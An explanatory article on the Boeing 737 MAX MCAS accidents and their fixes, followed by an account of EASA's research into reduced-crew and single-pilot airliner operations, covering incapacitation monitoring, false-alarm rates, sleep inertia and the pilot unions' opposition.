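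2. If the angle passed a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees. A full command therefore took about nine seconds.
3. When the angle fell again, the software moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, the movement stopped. If the angle still read high five seconds after the pilot released them, the software began a new command.

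With a vane stuck at a high reading, the fourth step meant that a pilot's override set off another nose-down command. If the pilot trimmed the nose up for two seconds, the system paused for five seconds and then commanded up to nine more seconds of nose-down movement. There would have been only one command if the pilot had never touched the switches.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, because the software bypassed the switch that normally lets pilots stop automatic trim this way. To disable MCAS, the crew had to use two cutout switches on the centre console, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

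### Lion Air Flight 610

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Its left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. A workshop had miscalibrated the left vane during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, describes the flight second by second in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

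From take-off, the captain's control column shook, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and height. At 6:22:33, with the flaps fully retracted, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain ordered the flaps extended again, which blocked MCAS, but there is no sign that he knew this. He also asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took more than a minute to find it, and it was the wrong checklist for a moving stabiliser.

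The flaps were retracted again at 6:25:27, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed in the same second. It activated 21 times in roughly the next five minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up each time and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's account records no mention of the trimming that had kept the aircraft level. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods. In the last minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer moved it back for 10. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain was talking to a controller and replied that it was OK. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

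A different crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the captain noticed the stabiliser moving and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and continued to the destination on manual trim. The NTSB says he reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light to an engineer, but does not mention him reporting the stabiliser movement.

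The FAA concluded from this earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could work out the problem and solve it with existing procedures. This was a bold conclusion, because one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had just died. The aircraft stayed in service, but on 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the flight manual and to instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

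### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines had revised its manual accordingly by the time Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019, with 157 people aboard. The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the left vane's reading begins to diverge. It soon jumps to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane shows about 15. The captain's column starts to shake. |
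| 8:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt. It lowers the nose to reach a false minimum speed, and disconnects after 32 seconds. |
| 8:40:00 | With the flaps in, MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the trim scale in nine seconds. |
| 8:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds and regains 0.2 units. |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS activates again. The captain trims against it for nine seconds. |
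| About 8:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew uses the cutout switches. The stabiliser stays at 2.3 units. |
| 8:41:21 | The speed passes the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. |
| 8:41:47 | The first officer offers to trim by hand. Nine seconds later he reports that it is not working. |
| 8:43:11 | Two short electric trim inputs show that the crew has switched the motor back on. |
| 8:43:21 | MCAS activates for five seconds and moves the stabiliser to 1 unit. |
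| 8:43:44 | The recording ends with the aircraft at 500 knots and its nose more than 40 degrees down. |

Everyone aboard died. The crew had used the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first activation. But the switches only stopped the motor, leaving the stabiliser more than two units nose-down from its position before MCAS acted. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The certification rules that KNKT reproduces allow 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one.

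The faulty vane had also corrupted the speed data, so the automatic throttle stopped receiving valid commands, and the crew got no explicit alert about this. The engines stayed at about 94 per cent, their take-off setting. The rising speed increased the force of the air on the stabiliser, which made the hand wheel harder to turn. The pilots probably switched the motor back on because they could not move the wheel and could not keep pulling back on the control column.

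### How the safety assessment went wrong

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's work. Pilots had tested this failure in a simulator in which engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The test pilots felt the control column grow heavy, but it did not shake, and their instruments agreed with each other. The crews of both accident flights had to recognise a moving stabiliser amid several other alarms.

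The NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the column.
- Trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised.

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. The third assumption fitted the accidents worst. The Ethiopian captain trimmed within seconds of the first activation, but undid only a small part of it. The first Lion Air crew used the cutout switches only after several activations, and the second crew never used them.

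KNKT reports that Boeing assessed the hazard of an unwanted stabiliser movement lasting three seconds. At MCAS's normal rate, that is 0.8 degrees, or a third of a full command. Boeing also tested full commands, and its test pilots could recover with the column alone. But MCAS limited the size of each command and not their total, so a vane that kept giving wrong readings could trigger repeated commands, each starting from where the last had left the stabiliser. On Flight 302, two full commands with no correction would have moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to the end of its range.

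MCAS had also gained authority during development. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. In the simulator, pilots rated a full mistaken command at low speed as a "minor" hazard. Boeing therefore kept its overall rating of "major", which was based on earlier high-speed tests, and decided that it did not need to repeat them. Boeing had compared the effects of single movements, but repeated movements were more dangerous.

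The US regulator, the FAA, did not catch these mistakes. AIN (2020) reports the findings of the US transport department's Inspector General. Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing trim system that would act only in limited conditions, so the FAA concentrated on features it considered riskier, such as the engines. Boeing did not share its formal risk assessments of MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. FAA managers said such late delivery was not unusual.

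The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a fault can set off before they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing those assumptions and to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

### Boeing, the pilots or both?

Official investigators disagreed about how much the crews' actions mattered. Indonesia's report lists nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), it found that Boeing set events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without other failures. The Ethiopian report blames Boeing alone, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), and French and American investigators criticised it for this. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments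 because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of their report. It objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance.

The cause of the Ethiopian sensor fault is also disputed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau lists electrical and flight control faults from earlier flights and argues that a bird strike cannot explain them. The bureau is right about those faults, but they do not rule out a bird strike on the day of the accident.

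The crew's actions deserved more study. With less engine power, the aircraft would have flown more slowly and the hand wheel would have been easier to turn. But the pilots' mistakes do not excuse a design in which one faulty vane made survival depend on a quick and nearly perfect response. Crews vary, and the previous Lion Air flight showed only that some would succeed.

### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. The FAA's review lists a correction for each fault.

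| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One wrong vane could activate MCAS. | The software compares both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. |
| MCAS activated again after the pilot trimmed. | It activates once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot do so again until the angle has fallen. |
| Repeated commands could overpower the column. | MCAS stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. |
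| Crews did not recognise the fault or respond as Boeing expected. | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots must complete special training. |
| The alert for disagreeing vanes worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. | The alert works on every aircraft. |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser. | Each of the two flight control computers checks the other's commands. |
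| A workshop had fitted out a vane with the wrong calibration. | Workshops make an independent final check, and airlines had to test both vanes before each aircraft returned to service. |

The 5.5-degree limit allows for ordinary sensor errors and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. When the vanes agree within that limit, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result, so a fluctuating reading from one vane has little effect.

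Boeing said in its statement on the Lion Air report that MCAS would now turn on only if both vanes agreed. But in the design the FAA approved, MCAS keeps working with one vane if the computers detect an electrical failure in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and such a failure would cause only one limited command.

The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, and its head expressed "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, according to FLYING (2020). Victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the process and the agency's ties to Boeing. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a paper on a US Senate committee's website, treats the original faults as breaches of the design rules. In its review, the FAA mostly calls them safety issues, but it acknowledges one breach,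 in the spacing of the stabiliser's wiring.

As part of the work on human error, Boeing tested the new design with four airline crews, each of which flew at least four of seven fault scenarios. Four crews are too few to show how the slowest pilots would react, but this matters less than before because the aircraft's safety no longer depends on a quick response.

### What a second sensor is worth

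A short calculation with assumed rates shows what comparing two vanes achieves. Suppose that each vane reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000 (probability p) and falsely low on another one in 100,000 (probability q), and that the two vanes fail independently. Suppose also that the real danger arises on one flight in 100,000.

With one vane, the chance of a false activation is p. If both must read high, it is p × p, or one in ten billion. The chance of missing a real danger rises from q to about 2q, because either vane can now block the activation. If any disagreement disables the system for the rest of the flight, as on the 737 MAX, a false high reading can also cause a miss, and the chance rises to about 2(p + q). Over ten million flights, including 100 with a real danger, the expected results are:

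| Design | False activations | Missed activations |
|---|---|---|
| One vane | 100 | 0.001 |
| Both vanes must read high | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Both must read high, and disagreement disables the system | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The second vane prevents almost all false activations and adds almost no missed ones. A false activation can happen on any flight, but an activation can be missed only on the few flights where the danger is real.

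The benefit depends on the vanes failing independently. If one in every hundred false high readings came from a cause that affected both vanes, such as ice or a shared calibration error, the two-vane designs would produce about one false activation in ten million flights. That is a thousand times the rate in the table, but still a hundredth of the rate with one vane.

Good sensors matter too. If two devices each independently missed one collapsed pilot in ten, a system that required both to agree would miss 19 per cent. This is a serious drawback for systems that monitor pilots' bodies. These systems also raise many false alarms.

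MCAS can switch itself off when its angle-of-attack sensors disagree because a fit crew can fly without it. An emergency system that did the same would leave an unconscious crew without help. A third independent sensor would help, since the system could follow any two that agreed. At the rates assumed above, the chance of either error would then be about three in ten billion. A cheaper method is to prompt the crew for a response when the sensors disagree.

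Boeing was also able to limit MCAS so that a pilot pulling on the column could always overcome it. An emergency system cannot be limited so tightly, because it may have to fly the whole approach and landing. A fit crew therefore needs an override that works at once, stays in effect after the pilot lets go, and leaves the aircraft easy to fly.

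## Airliners with one pilot awake in cruise

The usual safeguard when an airliner pilot is incapacitated is the other pilot, who can notice and take over. Manufacturers have asked European regulators to let that second pilot sleep for part of the flight. Sensors and software would then have to detect that the pilot on duty was incapacitated, wake the sleeping pilot and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime.

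### The two proposals

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to EASA, only small turboprops may fly at night or on instruments with one pilot. Airlines already use a limited exception called controlled rest, in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

EASA commissioned a study of two larger steps. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots are at the controls for take-off and landing, but one leaves the cockpit to sleep during the cruise. In simulator trials, the researchers assumed an absence of 150 minutes, including time to wake up fully and hear a briefing. The autopilot must be on, there must be no serious faults, and the crew must expect no bad weather. If any of this changes, the pilot at the controls calls the other back. In single-pilot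 operations, one pilot is alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, made the requests. Travel Tomorrow reports that they applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, while Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* puts their first approach in 2017. Forbes BiH also cites a Reuters report that Airbus had set up Project Connect with the airline Cathay Pacific, aiming to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. Lufthansa had also run trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

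Airbus argues that crews could organise their rest better under eMCO. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can sleep in turns, but under eMCO two pilots could do this on their own. Travel Tomorrow reports that a paper EASA sent to ICAO named lower operating costs as one of the reasons for the idea.

In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) could not tell whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would leave pilots better rested. They expected no economic gain unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators intended to. Yet an annex to the same report defines eMCO as a way to extend flight time by letting a minimum crew rest on board, which would be hard to do under the present limits. An airline that wanted to fly long routes with fewer pilots would probably need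 regulators both to allow eMCO and to relax those limits.

### What 6,300 pilots reported

For the study, NLR and DLR reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, ran two simulator experiments and surveyed European pilots through airlines and unions. In late 2023, 6,645 pilots completed the survey and another 4,646 started but didn't finish it. After removing unusable answers, Rutten and colleagues had 6,300 responses, of which 4,161 described a type of incapacitation or impairment clearly enough to classify.

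Fatigue led the list, with 39 per cent of those 4,161 responses. Stomach trouble followed with 28 per cent, infections with 14 and blocked ears, sinuses and similar problems with 10. Many pilots wrote that they had fallen asleep at the controls or had seen a colleague do so. The researchers also calculated how often pilots reported certain events:

| Event | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| A pilot asks a colleague whether they are too tired to fly | Once in 172 flight hours |
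| A pilot notices subtle incapacitation in a colleague | Once in 435 |
| A pilot feels ill and barely fit to fly | Once in 625 |
| A pilot takes control because of a colleague's subtle incapacitation | Once in 1,667 |
| A pilot takes control because of a colleague's total incapacitation | Once in 10,000 |

The last figure equals 100 cases per million hours, more than 200 times the published medical rate of 0.45. Several things could have inflated it. Pilots with an incident to report are more likely to finish such a survey. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, and some pilots entered 999 for frequency questions, presumably to mean "all the time". The researchers also averaged each pilot's personal rate, so someone with 300 flight hours counted as much as someone with 20,000. One respondent's answers implied a colleague's total incapacitation every 30 hours. Respondents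 may also have counted sleeping colleagues, whom the medical statistics exclude.

The survey is therefore poor evidence of how often pilots become incapacitated, but better evidence of the usual problems. Fatigue is the main complaint, and extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would leave a pilot alone for two hours or more in the quietest part of the flight.

The simulator trials support this concern. In one Airbus A320 simulator trial, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

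### Sensors for the heart, eyes, skin and brain

A monitoring system would have to detect incapacitation as well as the colleague it replaces. In the 1971 simulator experiment mentioned earlier, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice feigned subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the standard for a machine. The standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because a colleague can combine many small signs, such as pale skin, sweating, closed eyes or an odd choice on the autopilot panel, and can then ask a question.

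Each of the sensors in the 2024 incapacitation report by Rutten and colleagues covers only part of this.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Difficulties in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Cardiac arrest, stress, fatigue | Movement and even talking disturb chest electrodes. Wristbands are less accurate, and cameras need good light and a clear view of the face. |
| Eye movements and eyelids | Sleepiness, staring, loss of attention | Sunglasses, drooping eyelids and changing light interfere. A fixed camera loses the eyes when the pilot looks away. |
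| Electrical conductance of the skin | Changes in emotional arousal | The best places to measure are the palms and fingertips, which pilots need for flying. |
| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | Sleep, concentration, workload | Medical versions may need 64 or more electrodes on the scalp, and electromagnetic fields disturb them. Simpler headsets exist. |
| Oxygen in the brain's blood (fNIRS) | Activity in different areas of the brain | The signal responds slowly, calibration is long, and few researchers have used it in real time in aviation. |

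A missing heartbeat is the clearest sign of incapacitation, but a loose strap can produce the same signal. Heart and skin measurements also vary so much between people that the system first needs several minutes of data from the same pilot at rest. One hospital monitor uses forehead electrodes to track how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, but its makers did not design its algorithm to detect unconsciousness. Consumer watches can mistake movement for an abnormal heart rhythm.

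Rutten and colleagues think that artificial intelligence might improve the algorithms if developers aimed them specifically at sudden incapacitation in flight. Recordings of tired pilots are much easier to collect than recordings of such events, so a learned component will probably recognise drowsiness well long before anyone can measure how well it recognises a stroke.

Pilots would also have to accept the equipment. The final report rules out chest electrodes, brain electrodes and body thermometers because pilots would find them too intrusive. According to Rutten and colleagues, European data protection law and national rules on medical confidentiality prohibit using a person's medical data except in treatment or in an approved study with the person's consent. They conclude that these laws, together with pilots' refusal, may prevent any monitoring of vital signs by medical devices.

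An airline could ease the privacy problem by keeping the readings on the aircraft and deleting them after landing, but investigators would then lose the best evidence of whether an alarm was correct. As a compromise, the airline could keep only the readings from the few minutes around each alarm and let only safety investigators see them.

### Monitoring what the pilot does

A less intrusive method is to track the pilot's use of the controls. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor, the timer described earlier, works this way. In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar device, the Electronic Pilot Activity Monitor, which was connected to the flight management computer, the system display and the radio panel. If the pilot used none of them for a set period, a light came on, and after another minute an alarm sounded.

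Researchers tried the Airbus device with 28 pilots on 28 flights. They found that control inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably, and that the device might also need to measure eye movements. An algorithm that looks for illogical inputs would be of little use in a quiet cruise, when the pilot makes few inputs for it to analyze.

The monitor could prompt the pilot for a response, as the vigilance system in a locomotive does. Rutten and colleagues consider this possible and think the prompts could be less frequent than on trains. They also warn of strain injuries and automatic responses. The driver at Jumperkine was able to press the vigilance button while half asleep.

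Another suggestion is for cabin crew to visit the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average wait for the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a colleague's 90 seconds. A flight attendant might also miss subtle incapacitation, especially after asking the same questions on every visit. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew. Regular visits would still be worthwhile on passenger flights, because conversation relieves boredom and may keep a tired pilot awake.

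### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if it looked for something rare enough. The final report puts sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one case per million hours, which is the upper estimate in the table near the start. Two further figures are pure assumptions:

- The monitor detects 99 per cent of real cases.
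- It gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours.

In a million hours of flying, the monitor would then raise 0.99 real alarms on average and 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) = 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. Better detection would hardly help, since even a perfect monitor could add only 0.01 real alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about one per million hours.

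A pilot who flew alone for 400 hours a year would get a false alarm about once in 25 years, and might not notice the problem. But an airline whose pilots flew alone for a total of 200,000 hours a year would have 20 false alarms a year and a real one every five years, and its crews would soon learn to assume that a colleague was fine when the alarm went off.

Whether one real case in a hundred alarms is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. It may be acceptable if the alarm only wakes a colleague, since a false alarm then just interrupts their sleep. It would be a poor basis for an automatic diversion with 300 passengers aboard. Prompting the pilot to respond before raising the alarm would help here too. If 99 of every 100 fit pilots answered the prompt, and no collapsed pilot did, false alarms would fall to one per million hours and about half of the remaining alarms would be real.

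For drowsiness, by contrast, most alarms would be real. If subtle incapacitation occurs once in 435 hours, as the survey suggests, a monitor that detects only half of the cases would raise about 1,150 real alarms per million hours. With the same rate of false alarms, it would raise 100 false ones, so more than 90 per cent of its alarms would be real. The survey rate is probably too high, but even at a tenth of that rate, more than half of the alarms would be real. A monitor is therefore likely to be more useful for warning pilots that they are falling asleep than for detecting that a pilot has died.

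The base rate of incapacitation also affects how well a monitor must perform to be certified. European rules for large aircraft limit how often a failure may occur according to its consequences. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", and conclude that it may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots suddenly collapse once in a million hours, even an aircraft with no monitor would miss collapses at only a tenth of the permitted rate. For subtle incapacitation at the survey rate, the monitor would have to detect about 99.6 per cent of cases, which no existing device approaches. A useful requirement would have to specify the kind of incapacitation and the time allowed for detecting it.

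The published rates also conflict. The 2024 report gives 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours in one chapter but 0.45 per ten million in its conclusion, and the study's report on single-pilot flight repeats the lower rate. The original American count confirms the higher rate.

### Until the resting pilot is ready

When the pilot at the controls collapses, the aircraft has to fly safely for at least several minutes with no one able to fly it from the cockpit. This is easy in normal cruise because the autopilot continues along the route. It is harder when something else goes wrong at the same time, or when the event that disables the pilot also endangers the aircraft.

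| Danger | What the aircraft must do alone | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| A fault disconnects the autopilot | Keep at least basic automatic control after system failures | Airbus says that it has such an autopilot |
| Loss of cabin pressure | Start an emergency descent, usually to between 10,000 and 14,000 feet | Airbus, Dassault and Garmin have automatic descent systems |
| Another aircraft on a collision course | Follow the collision-avoidance system's command to climb or descend | Airbus offers this with the autopilot on |
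| High ground after an engine failure | Steer clear of the mountains while losing height | Fighters have Auto GCAS, and test pilots have tried versions for large military aircraft |
| Fire in an engine, the electronics bay or the cargo hold | Isolate and extinguish it | The study names no system that does all of this without a pilot |

Automatic descent matters most because a loss of cabin pressure can disable both pilots, as it did on Helios 522. After a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues doubt this is feasible and suggest the pilot might have to sleep with the mask on. An automatic descent takes the aircraft down to breathable air even if both pilots are incapacitated.

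Fire is harder for software to handle because the right response may be irreversible. When an engine catches fire, the crew shuts it down, and one pilot checks that the other has chosen the correct engine. Software would have to choose without that check. If a faulty sensor indicated a fire in the healthy engine, the software could shut that engine down, adding a second failure to the first. The 737 MAX accidents are a strong argument for requiring confirmation from independent sensors before such a system may act.

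Airlines could forbid solo cruising over very high ground, such as the Himalayas. This is the study's easiest answer to the mountain problem and needs no new technology.

Airbus has also tested functions beyond keeping the aircraft level. In its DragonFly project, publicised in January 2023, an A350-1000 test aircraft planned a diversion after a simulated crew incapacitation. The project also covered automatic landing and help with taxiing. Garmin's Autoland offers a similar sequence for light aircraft, but an airliner would have to meet far stricter safety targets. Test flights monitored by a healthy crew can show that the functions work, but not how often they would fail in service.

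The aircraft must also wake the resting pilot. Current airliners automatically sound a horn in the crew rest area after a fire warning or a rapid loss of pressure. In other emergencies, a pilot has to call the resting crew. An eMCO aircraft would need to sound the horn when its monitor detected incapacitation, and preferably give the reason in a few simple words, because the resting pilot would still be half asleep.

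### Sleep inertia

Sleep inertia is the grogginess, confusion and slow thinking that follow sleep. It can last up to 35 minutes, according to the literature that Rutten and colleagues reviewed. Of the 6,300 pilots in the survey, 4,794 said they had experienced it in flight. They estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average, with answers ranging from a few seconds to two hours. Pilots described slow reactions and an inability to deal with abnormal situations. Some said they did not know their own limits, which is dangerous in a pilot about to take command.

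A resting pilot called to an emergency would therefore be subtly incapacitated on arrival. If the monitor took 90 seconds to detect a collapse, the resting pilot took three minutes to reach the cockpit, and the grogginess lasted the full 35 minutes, the aircraft would have either nobody at the controls or a pilot with impaired judgement for almost 40 minutes. At 900 km/h, it would cover nearly 600 kilometres in that time.

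Existing guidance for controlled rest gives pilots 20 minutes away from the controls to recover after a nap. This works while the other pilot is well, but if that pilot has collapsed, no one else is there to enforce the delay or fly the aircraft. Most participants in the A350 simulator experiment had trouble keeping to a fixed recovery period even though their colleague was fit. Several called it unrealistic, especially the idea that a captain would stand by during an emergency. Letting pilots judge their own alertness would not solve the problem, because people tend to overestimate it.

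The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire. This is only partly reassuring, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit, though for less than three minutes, when the fire began. Crews also reported difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest. The returning pilot had missed more than an hour of decisions, weather and radio calls, and the other pilot had to explain them while dealing with the problem.

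A pilot who returns from rest to find the other pilot unconscious gets no explanation of what has happened. The returning pilot must first check whether the aircraft is safe, keep the colleague's body off the controls, and perhaps use a defibrillator. A screen listing the important changes since the rest began would help. Cabin crew could look after the patient if there were a prior agreement on who would be in charge.

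### Errors that nobody catches

The second pilot also checks the first one's work. In the A350 trials that EASA's contractors ran in Munich in September 2024, one pilot, alone at the controls, chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency in the cabin. The crew corrected the mistake after the resting pilot returned. Pilots who expected the work to build up and called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited.

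Software can check predictable tasks, such as by detecting that the crew has entered an impossible altitude. It is less able to judge whether an airport is a sensible choice for a sick passenger, given the weather, the hospital and the fuel. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural replacement for this part of the second pilot's work.

They also point out that the pilot at the controls would have to stay strapped in for the whole period in case of sudden turbulence, so could not go to the toilet. Healthy pilots take a toilet break about every two hours on average, so a period of 150 minutes is too long for many of them. If the need became urgent, the pilot would have to leave the seat or fly in distress while the colleague was still waking up. The study counts such a pilot as incapacitated. This can be predicted without a sensor, and shorter periods or a toilet inside the secure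 cockpit area would largely prevent it.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Removing the second pilot altogether would be a far bigger change. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, investigators recorded 32 incapacitations, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations in the same period, and the other pilot landed safely each time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who felt ill but landed safely might never appear in an accident database, but the airline record is still strong evidence for having a second pilot.

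In cruise, a system can take a minute or two to detect that the pilot has collapsed, but just above the runway it has to react almost at once. The aircraft must then be able to complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues point out that such an aircraft could practically fly itself. The remaining pilot would mostly watch the automation and occasionally have to make a difficult decision at short notice, which people do badly after hours of boredom.

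A pilot on the ground could support the pilot in the air by data link. If each aircraft had its own ground pilot, the airline would need just as many pilots and communication would be harder. A ground pilot who looked after several aircraft could be just as bored and surprised as the one in the air. An attacker might also interfere with the link, or it might fail during an emergency.

Medical limits would have to change under either proposal. The 1% rule depends on a second pilot being ready to take over, especially near the ground. Under eMCO, both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing, so the rule's reasoning would still apply to those phases. The new risk would arise in cruise, where the rule assumes that a pilot's collapse poses almost no danger. Single-pilot flight would remove the second pilot for the whole flight. Current European rules treat solo cruising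 as single-pilot flying, so they would exclude pilots aged 60 to 64 and those whose medical certificates require a co-pilot.

For about 40 years, the US FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, small jets designed for two pilots. In September 2026 it stopped, citing safety concerns and widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions (*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), these aircraft had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison suggests that aircraft design and training quality matter a great deal when a pilot flies alone, but it does not measure the value of a second pilot.

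### "Cannot be demonstrated"

The final report concludes that the research could not show eMCO to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The main obstacles are detecting incapacitation, replacing the second pilot's checks and coping with sleep inertia. EASA accepted this conclusion, but only for present cockpit designs and within the limits of the research.

The researchers could not assess the manufacturers' new systems because they were told what the systems were meant to achieve but given few details of how they would work. The researchers also ran only two simulator experiments, with few participants. Their conclusion is therefore weaker than a finding that eMCO is dangerous. EASA was still right to stop there, because those who want to remove a safeguard must show that doing so is safe, and Airbus and Dassault cannot expect credit for equipment they have not described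 in detail.

In *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, Goytia (2025) reports that in January 2025, five months before the final report, EASA postponed its decision on eMCO from 2027 to 2030. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. EASA's rulemaking now focuses on what it calls the "smart cockpit", which has functions that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. Manufacturers must first prove the benefits of this equipment on flights with two pilots.

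That order makes sense, because a second pilot can say whether each alarm was right. Evidence about false alarms and drowsiness would accumulate quickly, but evidence about medical collapse would not. At the false-alarm rate assumed above, a fleet would record 1,000 false alarms in ten million flight hours but only four or five medical incapacitations. That is too few to distinguish a monitor that detects 99 per cent of cases from one that detects 80 per cent.

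### The unions' campaign

Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The American union ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation have campaigned together since June 2023 under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". The European association argues that putting economic gains first has tended to harm safety. After the final report, it told FLYER that the idea of single-pilot airliners had stalled, at least for now.

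In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, ALPA's president, Ambrosi (2024), gives two examples of pilots working together. A FedEx crew avoided a collision with another airliner in fog at Austin in 2023, and an Alaska Airlines crew landed safely after a panel blew out of the fuselage in 2024. These are good arguments against single-pilot flight but weaker ones against eMCO, because the first emergency happened on approach and the second during the climb, when both pilots would still have been at the controls. The wrong diversion airport in the A350 simulator, though less dramatic, is more relevant to eMCO.

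The unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, just as manufacturers have one in selling new aircraft. The unions have also campaigned effectively. Francis (2025), writing for ALPA in *RCO Update*, reports that 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot rule. Supporters of eMCO submitted no paper at ICAO's 2025 assembly. ALPA credits its campaign for the delay to a reduced-crew A350, which people in the industry had expected by 2026, but the technical problems in the final report would probably have caused much of that delay anyway. Airbus argued that eMCO would relieve tired crews, and an ALPA lawyer answered that other countries should adopt better rest rules instead. That would address fatigue without removing a pilot, but airlines would have to pay for it.

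Neither Airbus nor Dassault appears to have announced a new date for eMCO in 2026, but work on the equipment continues. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne that September, as EASA moved towards specific requirements for them.

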